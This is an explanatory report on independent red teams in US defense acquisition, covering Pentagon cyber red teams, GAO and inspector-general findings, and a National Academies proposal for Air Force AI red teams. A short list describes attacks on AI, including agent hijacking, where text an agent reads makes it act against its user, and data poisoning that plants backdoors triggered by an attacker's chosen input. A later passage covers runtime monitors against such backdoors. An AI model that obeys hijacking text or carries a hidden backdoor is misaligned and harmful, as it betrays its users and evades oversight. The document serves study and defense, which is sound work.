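# Independent red teams in setting requirements and designing tests for AI systems

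## What an independent red team does, and where it enters a program

A red team is a group that attacks a system as an adversary would, to find how it fails. The practice began in the military, where an opposing force plays the enemy in an exercise so that commanders can learn what a real enemy might do. People working in computer and airport security adopted it, as have, more recently, developers and buyers of artificial intelligence. *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), a study by the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, broadened the term to include devil's advocates and advisory boards. The narrower meaning, a stand-in for the adversary, is the useful one for testing AI systems.

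A red team is independent when it does not answer to the program, the organization that builds or buys the system and is responsible for its cost and schedule. People in a program have deadlines, and they tend to share assumptions about how others will use what they have made. At the Council on Foreign Relations' launch of the 2015 book *Red Team*, the security scholar Micah Zenko said, "You can't grade your own homework." Zenko cited US airport screening, among other examples. Government testers had recently smuggled fake guns and explosives past the checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts.

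### From need to fielding

Suppose the US Air Force wants a drone that can pick out military vehicles on the ground. Someone has to turn that need into a requirement, a written statement of what the system must do, and how well, before the buyer accepts it. Until 2025, a joint process called JCIDS (the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System) governed this step across the Pentagon. In August 2025, the Department of Defense memorandum *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* ordered that the JCIDS manuals be ended within 120 days and left each military service to determine its own requirements. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, judged in December 2026 that weaknesses in the traditional policies had contributed to billions of dollars being spent on capabilities that did not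 consistently meet users' needs. New weapons take 12 years on average to reach the troops, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition*.

The requirement for the drone might specify what share of vehicles it must detect at a given distance, but it should not mention AI. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats the use of AI as a design choice for whoever designs a system to meet the requirement.

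The next step is the contract, which affects how much information testers get. The developer may regard the training data, the details of the model and the record of its earlier performance as intellectual property. If the government has not bought access to them, its testers probably won't see them. The guidebook therefore recommends that testers join the negotiations early to explain how much this information would save in later testing. It also suggests asking for bids at several levels of disclosure.

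Then the system goes through two kinds of test. Contractors and the government both do developmental testing during design, to find faults and check that the system meets its specifications. Operational testing puts the system in the hands of real users in realistic conditions, to judge whether it works for its mission. The test plan sets out which tests to run, under which conditions, and what counts as passing. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) explains that in the Air Force, the program's own management office writes the master plan. For major programs, the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) must also approve the operational part by law. A system that fails developmental testing goes back to its engineers, and one that fails operational testing goes back to developmental testing. A system that passes operational testing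 can go to the field.

This sequence does not hold for systems that learn from data. The National Academies committee called it certain that fielded models will meet conditions absent from their training data and behave unexpectedly. Engineers then retrain the models and have to test them again. The committee found no clear line between the developmental and operational phases for AI. It agreed with the operational test office that a substantive update to a mission-critical or safety-critical system needs an operational test before fielding.

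A red team can enter at any of these points. What it finds can change less and less as the program moves on.

| Stage | What a red team can attack | What a finding can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Need and requirement | The idea, on paper or in a war game | The requirement, or the decision to build at all |
| Contract | The draft terms | What the developer must hand over, and which attacks the system must withstand |
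| Developmental testing | Early models, components, training data | The design, the data and the test plan |
| Operational testing | The whole system with its users | The decision to produce it, the tactics for using it, the conditions of a retest |
| After fielding | The system in use, and each update | Limits on use, repairs, the requirement for the next version |

Late entry was a common complaint in the Defense Science Board study, which said organizations too often called for a red team after major problems had arisen or after they had spent too much to change course cheaply. Officials from one joint command wanted red teams brought in before large sums, "and therefore egos / careers", had gone into a concept. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) describes the same pattern in testing, where programs start from optimistic assumptions and tests expose the deficiencies late, which raises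 costs, causes delays and reduces capability. GAO wants testers involved from the acquisition strategy onward. However, the Board also warned that a heavy-handed red team can kill a promising idea before anyone has developed it.

Timing matters, but a red team's findings also have to reach the documents that engineers work from. The Defense Science Board described red teams in US missile defense that worked out which decoys and other countermeasures an enemy might build. Their results generally went into a list of "evaluate-to" threats, against which the agency would assess the system. Engineers designed the system against a separate list drawn from intelligence reports, and the red teams' list had little effect on the program by comparison. Another missile-defense effort asked young officers and engineers to build countermeasures from commercial parts, without giving them classified information.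 Several of the devices worked in flight tests, but the Board could not tell whether this effort had much influence on the design of the defenses.

### Requirements for systems that learn

Unlike a conventional program, which follows rules that somebody wrote, a machine-learning system derives its behavior from examples. The resulting model may have hundreds of millions of numerical settings, few of which mean anything by themselves, so nobody can tell from them how the drone will respond to a muddy truck at dusk. Testing it on a clean truck at noon doesn't show this either, because a small change in the input can produce a large change in the output. The Department of Defense test officials list that sensitivity among the reasons it is hard to generalize from particular tests, along with the opacity of some models, their complex dependence on the training data, and the speed at which the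 systems change during development.

A requirement to detect nine vehicles in ten doesn't specify which vehicles, in what light, or under how much camouflage. Requirements writers can add these conditions, but each one lengthens testing, and there are always more to add. The guidebook explains that a comparison with people doesn't solve the problem, because "detects targets as well as humans" could refer to the best human or the average one, to peak or typical performance, or to how seldom each does badly. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which call for systems to be "traceable" and "governable," among other things, are even harder to express as quantities a tester can measure.

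An adversary makes all this worse by seeking out the conditions that the requirement left out. Four types of attack recur in the testing of AI systems:

- Evasion alters what an AI system perceives so that it gives a wrong answer. Markings on a truck that cause the drone's software to overlook it would be an example.
- Data poisoning corrupts the data from which a system learns. The fault is then already inside the model when the developer delivers it.
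- Model extraction uses a system's answers to many queries to copy the model or to recover information about it. The attacker may want the copy for its own sake, or to rehearse other attacks on.
- Agent hijacking concerns AI agents, which carry out tasks such as sending messages or running programs. Text that the agent reads, in an e-mail or on a web page, makes it act against its user's wishes.

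The point at which a red team should enter a program depends on the type of attack. A red team looking for poisoning needs to see where the training data came from, so it has to be involved from the contract stage. Testing for evasion can wait until there is a working model. How far extraction or hijacking can go depends largely on two deployment choices: how many queries outsiders may make and what the agent has permission to do.

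### Finding a failure and measuring its rate

Developers also test their own systems, mostly to check that the systems work as designed. A penetration test is closer to red teaming. Specialists look for exploitable weaknesses in a particular network or application, within a scope agreed with the owner. A red team instead starts from an adversary's aim and may take any route its rules allow, including through the people who operate the system. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a fixed scoring method, so anyone can run it on several systems and compare the results.

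Members of a red team choose the test conditions themselves instead of working from a fixed set, and they pick those where they expect trouble. When they find a failure, they have shown that it is possible, but they have not measured how often it will occur, even if their report gives a percentage.

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined such percentages for "jailbreaks", attacks that get a chatbot to comply with requests it should refuse. An attack success rate is the fraction of attempts that a judge, human or automated, scores as successful. If one method scores 65 percent and another 40, that shows that the first is better only if both numbers estimate comparable things. Each number depends on what counts as success, which harmful goals the attackers pursue, and what resources and information they have. Some studies allow an attack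 many tries and count it as successful if any of them works, while others allow only one try. Chouldechova and colleagues liken comparing such results to comparing three-year survival under one medical treatment with two-year survival under another.

Even a well-designed benchmark has trouble with rare failures, and here the arithmetic is simple enough to follow. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares two possibilities: a system produces harmful output at rate $p$, or at half that rate. If $n$ independent prompts produce no harm at all, the odds on the worse possibility change by the factor

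$$\left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^n.$$

A clean result on 520 prompts, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench, gives a factor of about 0.07 when $p$ is one in a hundred, which is substantial evidence for the safer system. When $p$ is one in a thousand, the factor is 0.77, and the clean result barely changes the odds. Cutting the odds tenfold takes 458 prompts when $p$ is one in a hundred, and about 460,000 for a harm with $p$ at one in a hundred thousand.

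A single harmful output among the 520 is also weak evidence about the rate. With $p$ at one in a thousand, it multiplies the odds on the worse possibility by only 1.54. Kaur emphasizes that above roughly 1.3 in a thousand, a clean result is stronger evidence than one failure. The contrast is narrower than it sounds, because above about 2.7 in a thousand, one failure in 520 counts in the system's favor, since the worse system would have failed more often. But a failure that the team can reproduce does show that the system can fail in this way, a question that no number of clean results could have settled.

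The same reasoning applies to red teams that adapt their attacks as they go. In Kaur's illustration, a campaign that would succeed nine times in ten against an unsafe system and one time in ten against a safe one is highly informative when it fails, while a campaign that would succeed nine times in ten against both gives no information about which system it faced. Zenko said that professionals who break into buildings and computer networks "never fail". Their success shows the owner a way in, which is useful, but it is no basis for ranking one building's security above another's.

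A finding therefore needs a second step before it can become a number in a requirement. Testers take the condition the red team found, decide how it would vary in real use, sample from that range and count the failures. They also have to withhold some of the samples from the developer. Otherwise a later pass may mean only that the developer has tuned the system to the test.

### Four questions about independence

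The Defense Science Board saw the main difficulty of running a red team as a "tradeoff between independence and interaction". A team that works too closely with the program can end up "captured" by it, sometimes because its members try to guess what the sponsor wants to hear. A team that stays too far away does not learn enough to find what matters, and managers dismiss it as one more outside critic. Zenko heard the same from practitioners. One Marine Corps red teamer compared the team's position to that of children at a separate table, while teams too deep inside the institution ended up just going along with the mission. In *Red Team*, Zenko proposed semi-independence, with some sensitivity to the organization's constraints.

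None of this rests on a systematic comparison. The Board drew on briefings and its members' own service on red teams, and Zenko drew on more than 200 interviews. Zenko says private consultants only tell success stories. Still, the Board cited a program that seemed to have handled both sides of the tradeoff. Since the early 1970s, the US Navy had run a standing effort to find ways an enemy might detect its missile submarines. The team had detailed access to the submarine program, stable funding and freedom to criticize. It answered to a senior official who had the power to act and was outside the submarine program's management.

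The word "independent" is thus too coarse for most real teams, which are independent in some respects but not in others. Four questions help distinguish these teams.

A program that picks the component, the scenario and the permitted attacks can steer a capable red team away from the weak spot. Millennium Challenge, a large US military experiment in 2002, was supposed to give the opposing force some freedom of play, but the Defense Science Board concluded that the organizers had controlled events too closely to allow any.

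It matters who pays for the red team, because funding determines how long the team works and whom it can hire. A team that depends on the program for its next assignment also has a reason to be agreeable.

It matters who controls the red team's access. For an AI system, access can mean the training data and the model's internal settings, or only the screen that an ordinary user sees. Limited access is sometimes the right choice. The missile-defense agency had a team of British citizens work without direct contact with the US side, to learn how much an outsider could piece together from unclassified US sources and foreign ones. But if a team with little access finds no weaknesses, that is only weak evidence that the system has none.

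A red team's findings may have little effect if they go only to the officials responsible for the problem, so one safeguard is a second recipient outside the chain of command. In the 1990s, a Federal Aviation Administration red team got through airport security almost at will and reported this to those in charge. By Zenko's account, almost nothing happened, because arbitration reduced the airlines' fines to very little, and the team's leader became a whistleblower after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The Pentagon's operational test office reports to both the Secretary of Defense and Congress, and the public used to be able to read its findings. GAO reports that in May 2025 the Secretary ordered the office to drop every function not required by law and to cut its civilian staff. In August 2026 the Pentagon ended its public weapons-testing reports (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public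 weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). The Pentagon said the cuts to the office would save money, but critics expected costly mistakes.

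## The Pentagon's cyber red teams, the model for later AI teams

The Pentagon's red teams break into its own computer networks and weapon systems under detailed rules. In 2023, a National Academies committee used them as the model for the red teams it proposed for the Air Force's AI. They are a useful first case because auditors and testers have also published a good deal about how they have performed.

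Most of the rules for these teams are in the Department of Defense's *DOD Cyber Red Teams* (Instruction 8585.01), which took effect in January 2024. Under the instruction, a cyber red team can include military personnel, civilians and contractors, and its job is to show how an attack on a particular mission or capability would affect operations.

### Who lets a team attack

A military service or defense agency that wants a red team nominates one, and two other bodies must then approve it. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, certifies that the team can imitate cyber adversaries with minimal risk to the networks it enters. US Cyber Command, which runs military operations in computer networks, then accredits the team, authorizing it to operate across the boundaries between Pentagon networks. The Pentagon's chief information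 officer settles any challenge to these decisions. The system predates the instruction, since the Joint Chiefs of Staff had a manual on certification and accreditation by 2013.

Cyber Command also keeps track of which teams are working where, because a defender who spots an intruder needs to be able to find out whether it is a red team or a foreign government.

The Pentagon's operational test office oversees the red teams' work, from scheduling to reporting, for designated systems that the Pentagon is acquiring. Its manual, *Realistic Full Spectrum Survivability and Lethality Testing* (Department of Defense, 2024), requires operational testers to include a red team that meets the instruction's standards. The testers must represent the adversary's most likely and most dangerous courses of action, and allow the team "freedom of exploration" within the limits set by safety, law and the test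 plan.

Every team must be able to play three roles, unless the chief information officer waives one. Suppose a team is to attack the Air Force drone from the previous section:

- As a *tester*, it works with the drone's test organization or program office while the Air Force is still acquiring the drone. It looks for a way in, perhaps through a laptop that mechanics plug into the aircraft, and shows what an attacker could do from there. The program may know all about this and even help.
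- As an *assessor*, it attacks the live networks on which the drone depends, and hardly anyone knows what it is doing.
- As an *aggressor*, it plays the enemy in a military exercise, if possible with the known techniques of a particular adversary. The exercise's controllers set the pace and decide which disruptions to allow, because the main purpose is to train people.

The few people who know about an assessor's actions are called trusted agents. They help plan and coordinate the operation and keep defenders from confusing it with a real attack. They sign a non-disclosure agreement before they learn anything. Without permission, they may not reveal when the operation begins or ends, what it targets or which techniques it uses. If the defenders knew these things, the test would show only how they perform when expecting an attack.

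Afterwards the red team reports to the organization that requested it, describing the flaws, the methods and any effects on the mission. That organization draws up a plan for how and when it will correct the flaws. The service or agency must also record whether it accepted each flaw, reduced the danger or removed the flaw. The organization must then destroy any records that would help its defenders recognize the red team's network addresses and signatures the next time.

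### How independent the teams are

Most of these teams belong to the military services whose systems they test. Each service sets its teams' chain of command and develops and funds their training. An Air Force red team attacking an Air Force drone therefore works outside the drone's program but still reports to the Air Force.

The customer usually chooses the target. A program office or test organization can book a team directly, but requests that might overlap with the work of Cyber Command's own forces go through Cyber Command. If a system is on the operational test office's oversight list, the program has less control over its operational tests because that office must approve the test plan. Once the test starts, the team largely chooses how to attack.

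Red teams get their funding and resources from several sources. The service pays for a team's training and tools. For tests of a new system, the program manager must ensure that a red team and resources for repairs and retests are available. For exercises, the operational test office supplies resources through its Cyber Assessment Program, which Congress ordered and which dates from fiscal 2003, according to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). A team thus doesn't depend on any one acquisition program to survive, although a program that sets aside little time for testing will get a shallow test.

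Officials in the service or agency that owns a network authorize the red team's entry for specific events. The instruction requires the heads of these organizations to open Pentagon networks to red teams, but it does not bind contractors. Under the Department of Defense manual, access to a contractor's facilities, source code and development networks depends on the contract, which testers are supposed to help the program manager write.

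The teams look most independent in who receives their reports. The organization they attacked gets the report, but the services must also send the findings, and what they did about them, to Cyber Command, the NSA, the relevant regional commanders and, when required, the operational test office. These recipients are all outside the program but inside the Pentagon, and the public seldom learns the details.

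### What the attacks found

The main finding of GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) was that nearly all the major weapon programs that went through operational testing from 2012 to 2017 had flaws an adversary could use to disrupt the mission. GAO drew on reports of cyber tests from those years, which covered at least one weapon program from each service. It also interviewed the NSA, the military test organizations and nine program offices chosen for variety rather than as a representative sample. GAO calls the attackers "test teams", a term that may cover more than the certified red teams.

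One two-person team got into a weapon system within an hour and had full control within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. A test official told GAO that such times mean little, because an adversary willing to spend months on an attack won't care whether a password takes hours or days to guess.

Once inside, one team watched the operators' screens in real time and could manipulate the system. Others copied, changed or deleted data. Testers had to stop one test for safety reasons after merely scanning the system. One system did keep out remote attackers, but it did not stop insiders or outsiders who had physical access.

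Defenders often failed to notice the red teams. One team worked undetected for several weeks, and another escaped notice while being deliberately "noisy". A third rebooted a system to imitate an attack, but the operators did not suspect one because the system often crashed anyway. Another system's intrusion alarm worked correctly, but it was always red, so people had stopped paying attention to it. Some officials offered GAO a checklist of security controls as evidence that their systems were secure, but a checklist would not have revealed any of these problems.

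Other officials called the tests unrealistic because the testers had received more information about the system than an adversary would have. Test organizations and the NSA replied that real adversaries don't face the testers' deadlines and limited funding, so the extra information helps testers simulate a capable adversary. That is a good answer if the aim is to find flaws, but less convincing if the aim is to estimate how likely a real attack is to succeed.

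The more recent public record has less detail on individual systems. DOT&E reported in March 2026 that the Cyber Assessment Program had supported more than 70 events in fiscal 2025. Sixteen assessed how attacks affected missions during exercises. In nine others, teams tested the physical security of facilities to see what network access an intruder could gain by breaching it. The classified results went to the owners of the networks or missions, and the public report gives no success rates, so the total measures only activity. The report may be one of the last public accounts of this kind, now that the Pentagon has stopped publishing its weapons-testing reports.

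Two of the trends in the report have more than one possible explanation. Red teams are finding it harder to get into networks and stay there. Defenses may have improved, but the office also says the teams need more resources, so they may instead be falling behind. Navy ships reported more cyber incidents when red teams attacked them. The office welcomes this and credits a team of defenders embedded with the ships and the prepared responses they hand out before each assessment. Some of the improvement may therefore come from crews knowing what to expect.

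### Findings that nobody fixed

GAO read one test report on a system whose program had corrected one of the 20 flaws found in an earlier assessment. The new team used the same flaws to take control of the system. Program officials said they had identified a solution but that, for some reason, nobody had implemented it, which they blamed on contractor error. In another test, the team exploited 10 flaws that earlier assessments had identified.

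The Pentagon Office of Inspector General's *Followup Audit on Corrective Actions Taken by DoD Components* (2020, audit 2020-067) examined whether the red teams and the organizations they served had corrected problems identified in an earlier audit. The auditors found that no organization in the Pentagon was responsible for making sure that anyone acted on the red teams' findings, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon's cyber red teams get clearer roles, governance*. Each service or agency also had its own way of staffing and training its teams and prioritizing missions.

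In an undated online tracker, the DoD OIG lists four of the audit's recommendations as open. One is for US Southern Command, which is responsible for Central and South America and the Caribbean, to rank its unmitigated flaws by risk, act immediately on the high-risk ones, and put any it can't mitigate right away into an approved plan. The other three are for the Pentagon to work out how many red teams it needs and how to staff them, what training their members should have, and which basic tools they require.

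The office had also planned to check whether anyone fixed the flaws that testers found in systems still being acquired. A January 2020 memo on that project, DoD OIG's *Audit of Corrective Actions Taken by DoD Components* (2020), has "termination" in its file name, so the office seems to have dropped the project. This is a pity, because GAO's examples show that programs can leave flaws open for years but don't show how many programs do.

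The 2024 instruction is partly a response to the audit. Each service or agency must now have a single office that tracks the findings and what happens to them, and Cyber Command must develop a process to track each repair until it is complete. But the Department of Defense set no common deadline for repairs, and an owner can still choose to accept a flaw instead of repairing it.

Accepting a known flaw for a time can be sensible. Officials from one program told GAO that they were supposed to install software patches within 21 days of release, but that fully testing a patch could take months. Testing matters because a faulty patch that would be a nuisance in an e-mail system could be catastrophic in an aircraft. But outsiders can't easily distinguish an owner who has weighed a flaw and accepted it from one who never got around to fixing it. The new records will help only if somebody checks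 the reasons owners give for accepting flaws.

Secrecy also allows flaws to recur in new systems. Details of weaknesses in fielded weapons are typically classified top secret or higher, and the Pentagon officials who assessed such weaknesses told GAO that they were not allowed to share specific ones with other programs. Some experts said that new systems contained flawed designs because the designers did not know the same designs had caused problems elsewhere.

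The Cyber Assessment Program has tried a more cooperative approach, which the industry calls purple teaming. Red teams and defenders share what they learn as they go, so the system's owner can repair flaws almost immediately and check the repairs. DOT&E reports excellent feedback from local defenders. Because the attack doesn't surprise the defenders, these exercises can't show whether they would have noticed it by themselves.

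### Too little time, too few people

Most of the tests in GAO's review lasted between a few days and a few weeks. One team had only 41 hours with a system because outside events cut its test short. Teams with limited time look for the easiest way in and leave other flaws undiscovered.

The rules also barred teams from some routes that a real adversary might take. One team was not allowed to attack the contractor's corporate networks, even though the weapon system used them. Another could not use classified networks, and a third had to work in a laboratory with simulated outside connections. The tests generally imitated attackers of low to moderate skill.

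During exercises in fiscal 2025, commanders were still cautious about attacks that might spoil the training, although they allowed controlled ones with little impact. To get around the time limit, a red team can stay inside a network for much longer, as a foreign intelligence service would, and use the access it gains for several exercises. The operational test office counted six such campaigns that year.

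Most of the programs and test organizations that GAO met with had trouble hiring and keeping people with the right expertise, and test officials said staff tended to leave for the private sector once they had experience. GAO cited a 2014 estimate by the research organization RAND that the most capable specialists could earn more than $200,000 to $250,000 a year, far above the Pentagon's pay scale. The 2024 instruction calls for a special recruitment plan and requires the services to report each year how many requests for red teams they could not meet.

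Red teams also often arrived late, and before about 2014 they did not test some systems at all. Test officials told GAO that program offices used to avoid cyber assessments by arguing that their systems had no cybersecurity requirements and so should not be evaluated on cybersecurity. Those assessments would have exposed the gap in the requirements.

### From findings to requirements

In 2014 the Pentagon ordered that operational tests of major weapons reflect cyber threats as rigorously as other threats. A year later it revised the JCIDS requirements manual, then in force, to require that new systems be able to work in a degraded cyber environment. GAO does not trace either change to a particular red team attack. Advisory bodies had been warning about the problem for decades, so the test results were probably one influence among several. The new requirements applied mainly to new programs,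 and GAO expected that those systems might not reach operational testing for many years.

If a red team discovers a danger that the requirements overlooked, the operational test office's 2024 manual gives testers a more direct, formal way to have it written into the developer's contract. Testers must identify weak or missing requirements and judge whether the existing ones can be tested with statistical confidence. The program manager must then use their findings in writing contracts and in hardening the system.

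The examples in the fiscal 2025 report are more about decisions on systems than about requirements. The Air Force asked the test office to assess the risks of a new information-technology service before extending it from a few bases to the whole department. The commander approved the expansion after receiving the results, though the public report does not mention any change to the service. Six assessments of the Joint Fires Network, a targeting network that the US Indo-Pacific Command treats as a priority, identified potential weaknesses and helped the developers correct problems early.

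### What carries over to AI

Much of this organization would work equally well for AI. A service could own an AI red team while another body certifies it, and trusted agents could keep the timing of an attack secret from the operators. Requiring a record of what happened to every finding would be just as useful. The rule about destroying records of the red team's addresses is similar to holding out test data, where testers keep some samples from the developer.

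An AI system also needs ordinary cyber red teams. The drone's recognition software runs on computers, and an intruder who reaches the training data could poison it or steal the finished model.

To certify a team, the NSA judges whether it can imitate cyber adversaries and move through networks safely. People who are very good at this may know little about evasion or data poisoning. In October 2024 the Cyber Assessment Program took part in an event at a naval warfare center that paired attacking and defending AI systems, so the Pentagon could learn how to evaluate their security. During the fiscal year it also hosted three working groups on assessment methods and on tools for "counter-AI" red teams. So by late 2025 the office had plenty of interest from commands but was still developing its methods.

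AI red teams would also need new rules for access. The people who control a Pentagon network can let a red team into it, but they cannot open up training data or model settings that the government has not bought access to. GAO's example of the off-limits corporate network suggests that red teams can be shut out when access isn't settled in advance.

The biggest difference is in the repairs. A software flaw often has a definite location. If the flaw is a default password, someone changes it, a tester confirms that the old one no longer works, and the finding is closed. If a red team finds markings that make the drone overlook a truck, the engineers have no faulty line of code to correct. They may have to collect images of trucks with such markings and retrain the model. Retraining can change how the model handles other vehicles, so testers have to repeat tests that the old model had passed.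 The drone will probably still miss some marked trucks, though fewer than before.

For weaknesses of this kind, a useful record would give the failure rate before and after the repair, measured on held-out test data. The label "mitigated" would be accurate in most cases but would convey very little.

The owner of an AI system can address some weaknesses without retraining the model. For example, the owner can reduce an agent's permissions to guard against hijacking, or lower the limit on queries to guard against model extraction. These measures make the system somewhat less useful. For the drone, a similar measure might be to require a person to review the images before anyone relies on the software's vehicle count.

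A program has to plan for any necessary retraining before the red team arrives. The 2024 manual already makes the program manager responsible for having the resources for repairs and retests, and it lists the contractor's duty to repair flaws among the items a contract should cover. For an AI system, those resources would have to include new data, computing time and a developer still under contract to use them. One program in GAO's review left 19 of 20 flaws open even though it had a solution. A program that must first gather data and train a new model will find it even easier to leave flaws open.

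## The 2023 National Academies proposal for Air Force AI red teams

An Air Force intelligence officer proposed a military AI red team in September 2021, two years before the National Academies did. DeHenre (2021) called for a team that would attack the Pentagon's machine-learning systems, show how their weaknesses could affect operations, and recommend ways to make them more robust. At a conference that month, Lt. Gen. Mary O'Brien, the Air Force's deputy chief of staff for intelligence and cyber operations, recalled that DeHenre had come back from a fellowship at MIT and asked which organization defended the service's algorithms. According to Defense One's *Vulnerabilities May Slow Air Force’s Adoption of Artificial Intelligence*, O'Brien replied "You're it!", meaning that there wasn't one.

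DeHenre wanted a single team for the whole Pentagon. At first, it would rely on researchers and contractors for technical skill and on officers for knowledge of operations. Eventually the Pentagon would staff and direct the team itself, because DeHenre thought the military should not contract out some parts of warfare.

The Air Force later asked the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering, how it should test AI. In the resulting report, *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), the committee found that the service had largely improvised its AI tests. The proposal for red teams is in chapter 4, *Evolution of Test and Evaluation in Future AI-Based DAF Systems*. (DAF is the Department of the Air Force, which includes the Space Force.)

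### Unsettled requirements

For a conventional weapon, the Pentagon sets most performance figures during design, and testers later check whether the weapon meets them. The people who briefed the committee wanted requirements for AI to reflect the needs of its users. They also admitted that such requirements are hard to write, because a model's performance can change with every update and with the data it receives. Testers therefore don't know what standard a model should meet by itself, and they know even less about what standard it should meet once it is built into a weapon.

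Most fielded models don't learn on their own, and they generally produce the same output from the same input. The variation comes from the data, which may contain noise, gaps or the effects of bad weather. Other sensing systems have this problem too, but the committee said that many AI models respond to such disturbances in ways that are poorly understood in theory, and that the models often fail in unintuitive ways.

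A requirement can be so broad that a contractor can meet it with something the users don't want. If it is too narrow, testers may have to reject a system that did better than anyone expected but missed one required number. The committee advised the Air Force to link AI products to existing JCIDS requirements whenever possible, instead of putting each product through the full process. Now that the Pentagon has ordered an end to the JCIDS manuals, the service would need another source of ready-made requirements.

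The committee's example was Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to use software to analyze drone video. The Maven team searched the JCIDS databases for requirements where units had already asked for this kind of help. When a commercial algorithm suited one of these requirements, the team's testers wrote testable performance measures. They then examined the quality of the data and tested each model, first by itself, then as part of the larger system in a laboratory, and finally in flight.

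Nobody had set a formal requirement for how well a model should perform. Acceptance depended mainly on the team and the users agreeing that the model had done well enough under operational conditions, compared with existing systems that didn't use AI. To help reach that agreement, the testers translated their statistics into terms that mattered to the users. For instance, a tester might measure recall, the share of real vehicles that the software finds, while an analyst might prefer to know how many trucks it would miss in a shift.

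This seems a sensible way to choose a tool for analysts who would otherwise go through the video without it. The committee acknowledged that it can lead to vague specifications, and to contracts that don't match what users need, but thought constant discussion would reduce both risks. The stakes have since risen. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used the Maven Smart System, with Anthropic's model Claude, to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 campaign against Iran. An agreement that the software outperforms the old method is also less reassuring if an enemy can fool the software with a trick that would not have fooled an analyst.

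### Presuming an attack at every stage

The National Academies committee called red teams a critical component of both test design and the requirements process. Developers and users can agree on what a model should do without knowing how an enemy would try to defeat it, and the committee wanted red teams to supply that knowledge. It said the teams should be able to imitate a rival power's present and future capabilities and should assume an attack at every stage of a system's life.

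In the earlier Air Force drone example, an enemy might corrupt public images before the developer collects them for training. Once the drone is in use, the Air Force will want to retrain it on images from the field. May Casterline, a co-chair of the committee and a data scientist at Nvidia, told Federal News Network that this retraining should keep pace with changes on the ground. But each round of retraining gives the enemy another chance to influence what the drone learns. In chapter 5, *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions*, the committee noted that separating training data from operational networks offers some protection but makes quick updates harder.

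Some poisoned models contain a backdoor, meaning they behave normally until they encounter a trigger the attacker has chosen. The committee considered it impossible in practice to test for every trigger. It suggested adding a monitor to detect drops in performance while the system is running. Testers would simulate a backdoor attack and check whether the monitor detected it. A red team that demonstrated a backdoor might contribute both a new requirement that the drone have such a monitor and a test for the monitor.

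Recommendation 4-4 is that the Air Force should establish an AI red-teaming activity, test systems against the threats it uncovers, and coordinate investments to address its findings and add to private research. The recommendation does not mention independence or requirements, although the chapter discusses both. The Air Force could therefore follow it fully with a team that worked for a program and had no role in setting the program's requirements.

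The chapter supports the proposal mainly by analogy to "red air", the pilots who play the enemy in training, and to cyber red teams. The cyber teams' record is good evidence that an AI red team would find weaknesses, but weaker evidence that anyone would change a requirement as a result, since programs left many of the cyber teams' findings uncorrected for years.

### Integral and independent

The committee wanted red teams to be "integral" to AI testing, "although independent", and placed them under a senior official it called the AI test champion. The champion, a general or senior civilian executive, would report to the Secretary of the Air Force and have the authority to change how the whole department tests AI. The committee had found that nobody below the Secretary and the service chiefs had that authority. In 2022 the Air Force had made the commander of a test unit its chief of AI test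 and operations, which the committee welcomed but considered insufficient.

A team can be both integral and independent if the words refer to different things. It can join early, see the training data and help design the tests while somebody outside the program chooses its targets, pays for it and receives its reports. The committee said more about the first part of this arrangement than about the second:

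- **Target:** The champion would direct the teams and so would presumably choose what they attack. The committee set no rule for what happens if a program objects.
- **Money:** The champion would have resources for AI testing, but the committee did not propose a protected budget for the red teams.
- **Access:** The teams would take part throughout the system's life. The committee also wanted the champion to offer programs standard contract terms on data rights, which would help if programs used them.
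- **Reports:** Findings would go to the champion, and through the champion could reach the Secretary. The committee did not name a recipient outside the Air Force.

These arrangements would make the teams fairly independent of the programs whose systems they attack and would fit the Air Force's general policy for testers. The Department of the Air Force's *Test and Evaluation* (2025) requires testers to report through a chain of command separate from the organization that develops or buys the system. The Air Force's operational test center reports directly to the Chief of Staff.

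The teams would be less independent of the testers. If a red team defeated a drone that had just passed its tests, it would also have found a fault in the tests, and it would have to report this to the champion, who is responsible for them. The committee compared its arrangement to the operational test office's use of cyber red teams, but that office is outside the military services and also reports to Congress. An easy way to get the Air Force teams' findings outside the service would be to send that office a copy of each one.

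### What an enemy can reach

Some of the committee's findings complicate its proposal. The committee found that existing research on attacks against AI considers attackers with unimpeded access to the model (Finding 5-1). For example, a researcher who can read a model's internal settings can calculate which small change to an image will mislead it. An enemy usually can't read the settings of a model on a protected military network, so the committee judged these attacks unlikely to be practical against fielded Air Force systems.

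This is a reason to spend the money on ordinary cyber red teams, and the committee did regard cyber defense as the first line of protection against many, and probably most, attacks on AI. But later in the chapter it listed attacks that don't need such access. An enemy can alter the scene in front of the sensor, for example with camouflage. It may be able to learn about the training data from the model's responses. It can also develop an attack on a model it has and then use it against the Air Force's model, since such attacks often carry over from one model to another.

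The finding is therefore better understood as advice about which attacks to take seriously. A red team could begin with full access to the drone's model, which is the quickest way to find weaknesses, and then try the same attacks with only the information an enemy might have. If an attack still works, the drone needs to be more robust. If it works only with full access, requiring better protection of the model may be enough. The committee recommended research both on enemies who stay outside the network and rely on camouflage and concealment, and on enemies who break in first.

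### Defenses against yesterday's attack

In Finding 5-2, the committee criticized research for measuring attacks and defenses on benchmark datasets, which don't adequately simulate attacks in the field. It also observed that making a model more robust often seems to lower its performance, and that researchers don't understand this trade-off even on the benchmarks. It said that defenses designed for known attacks are not effective against new ones.

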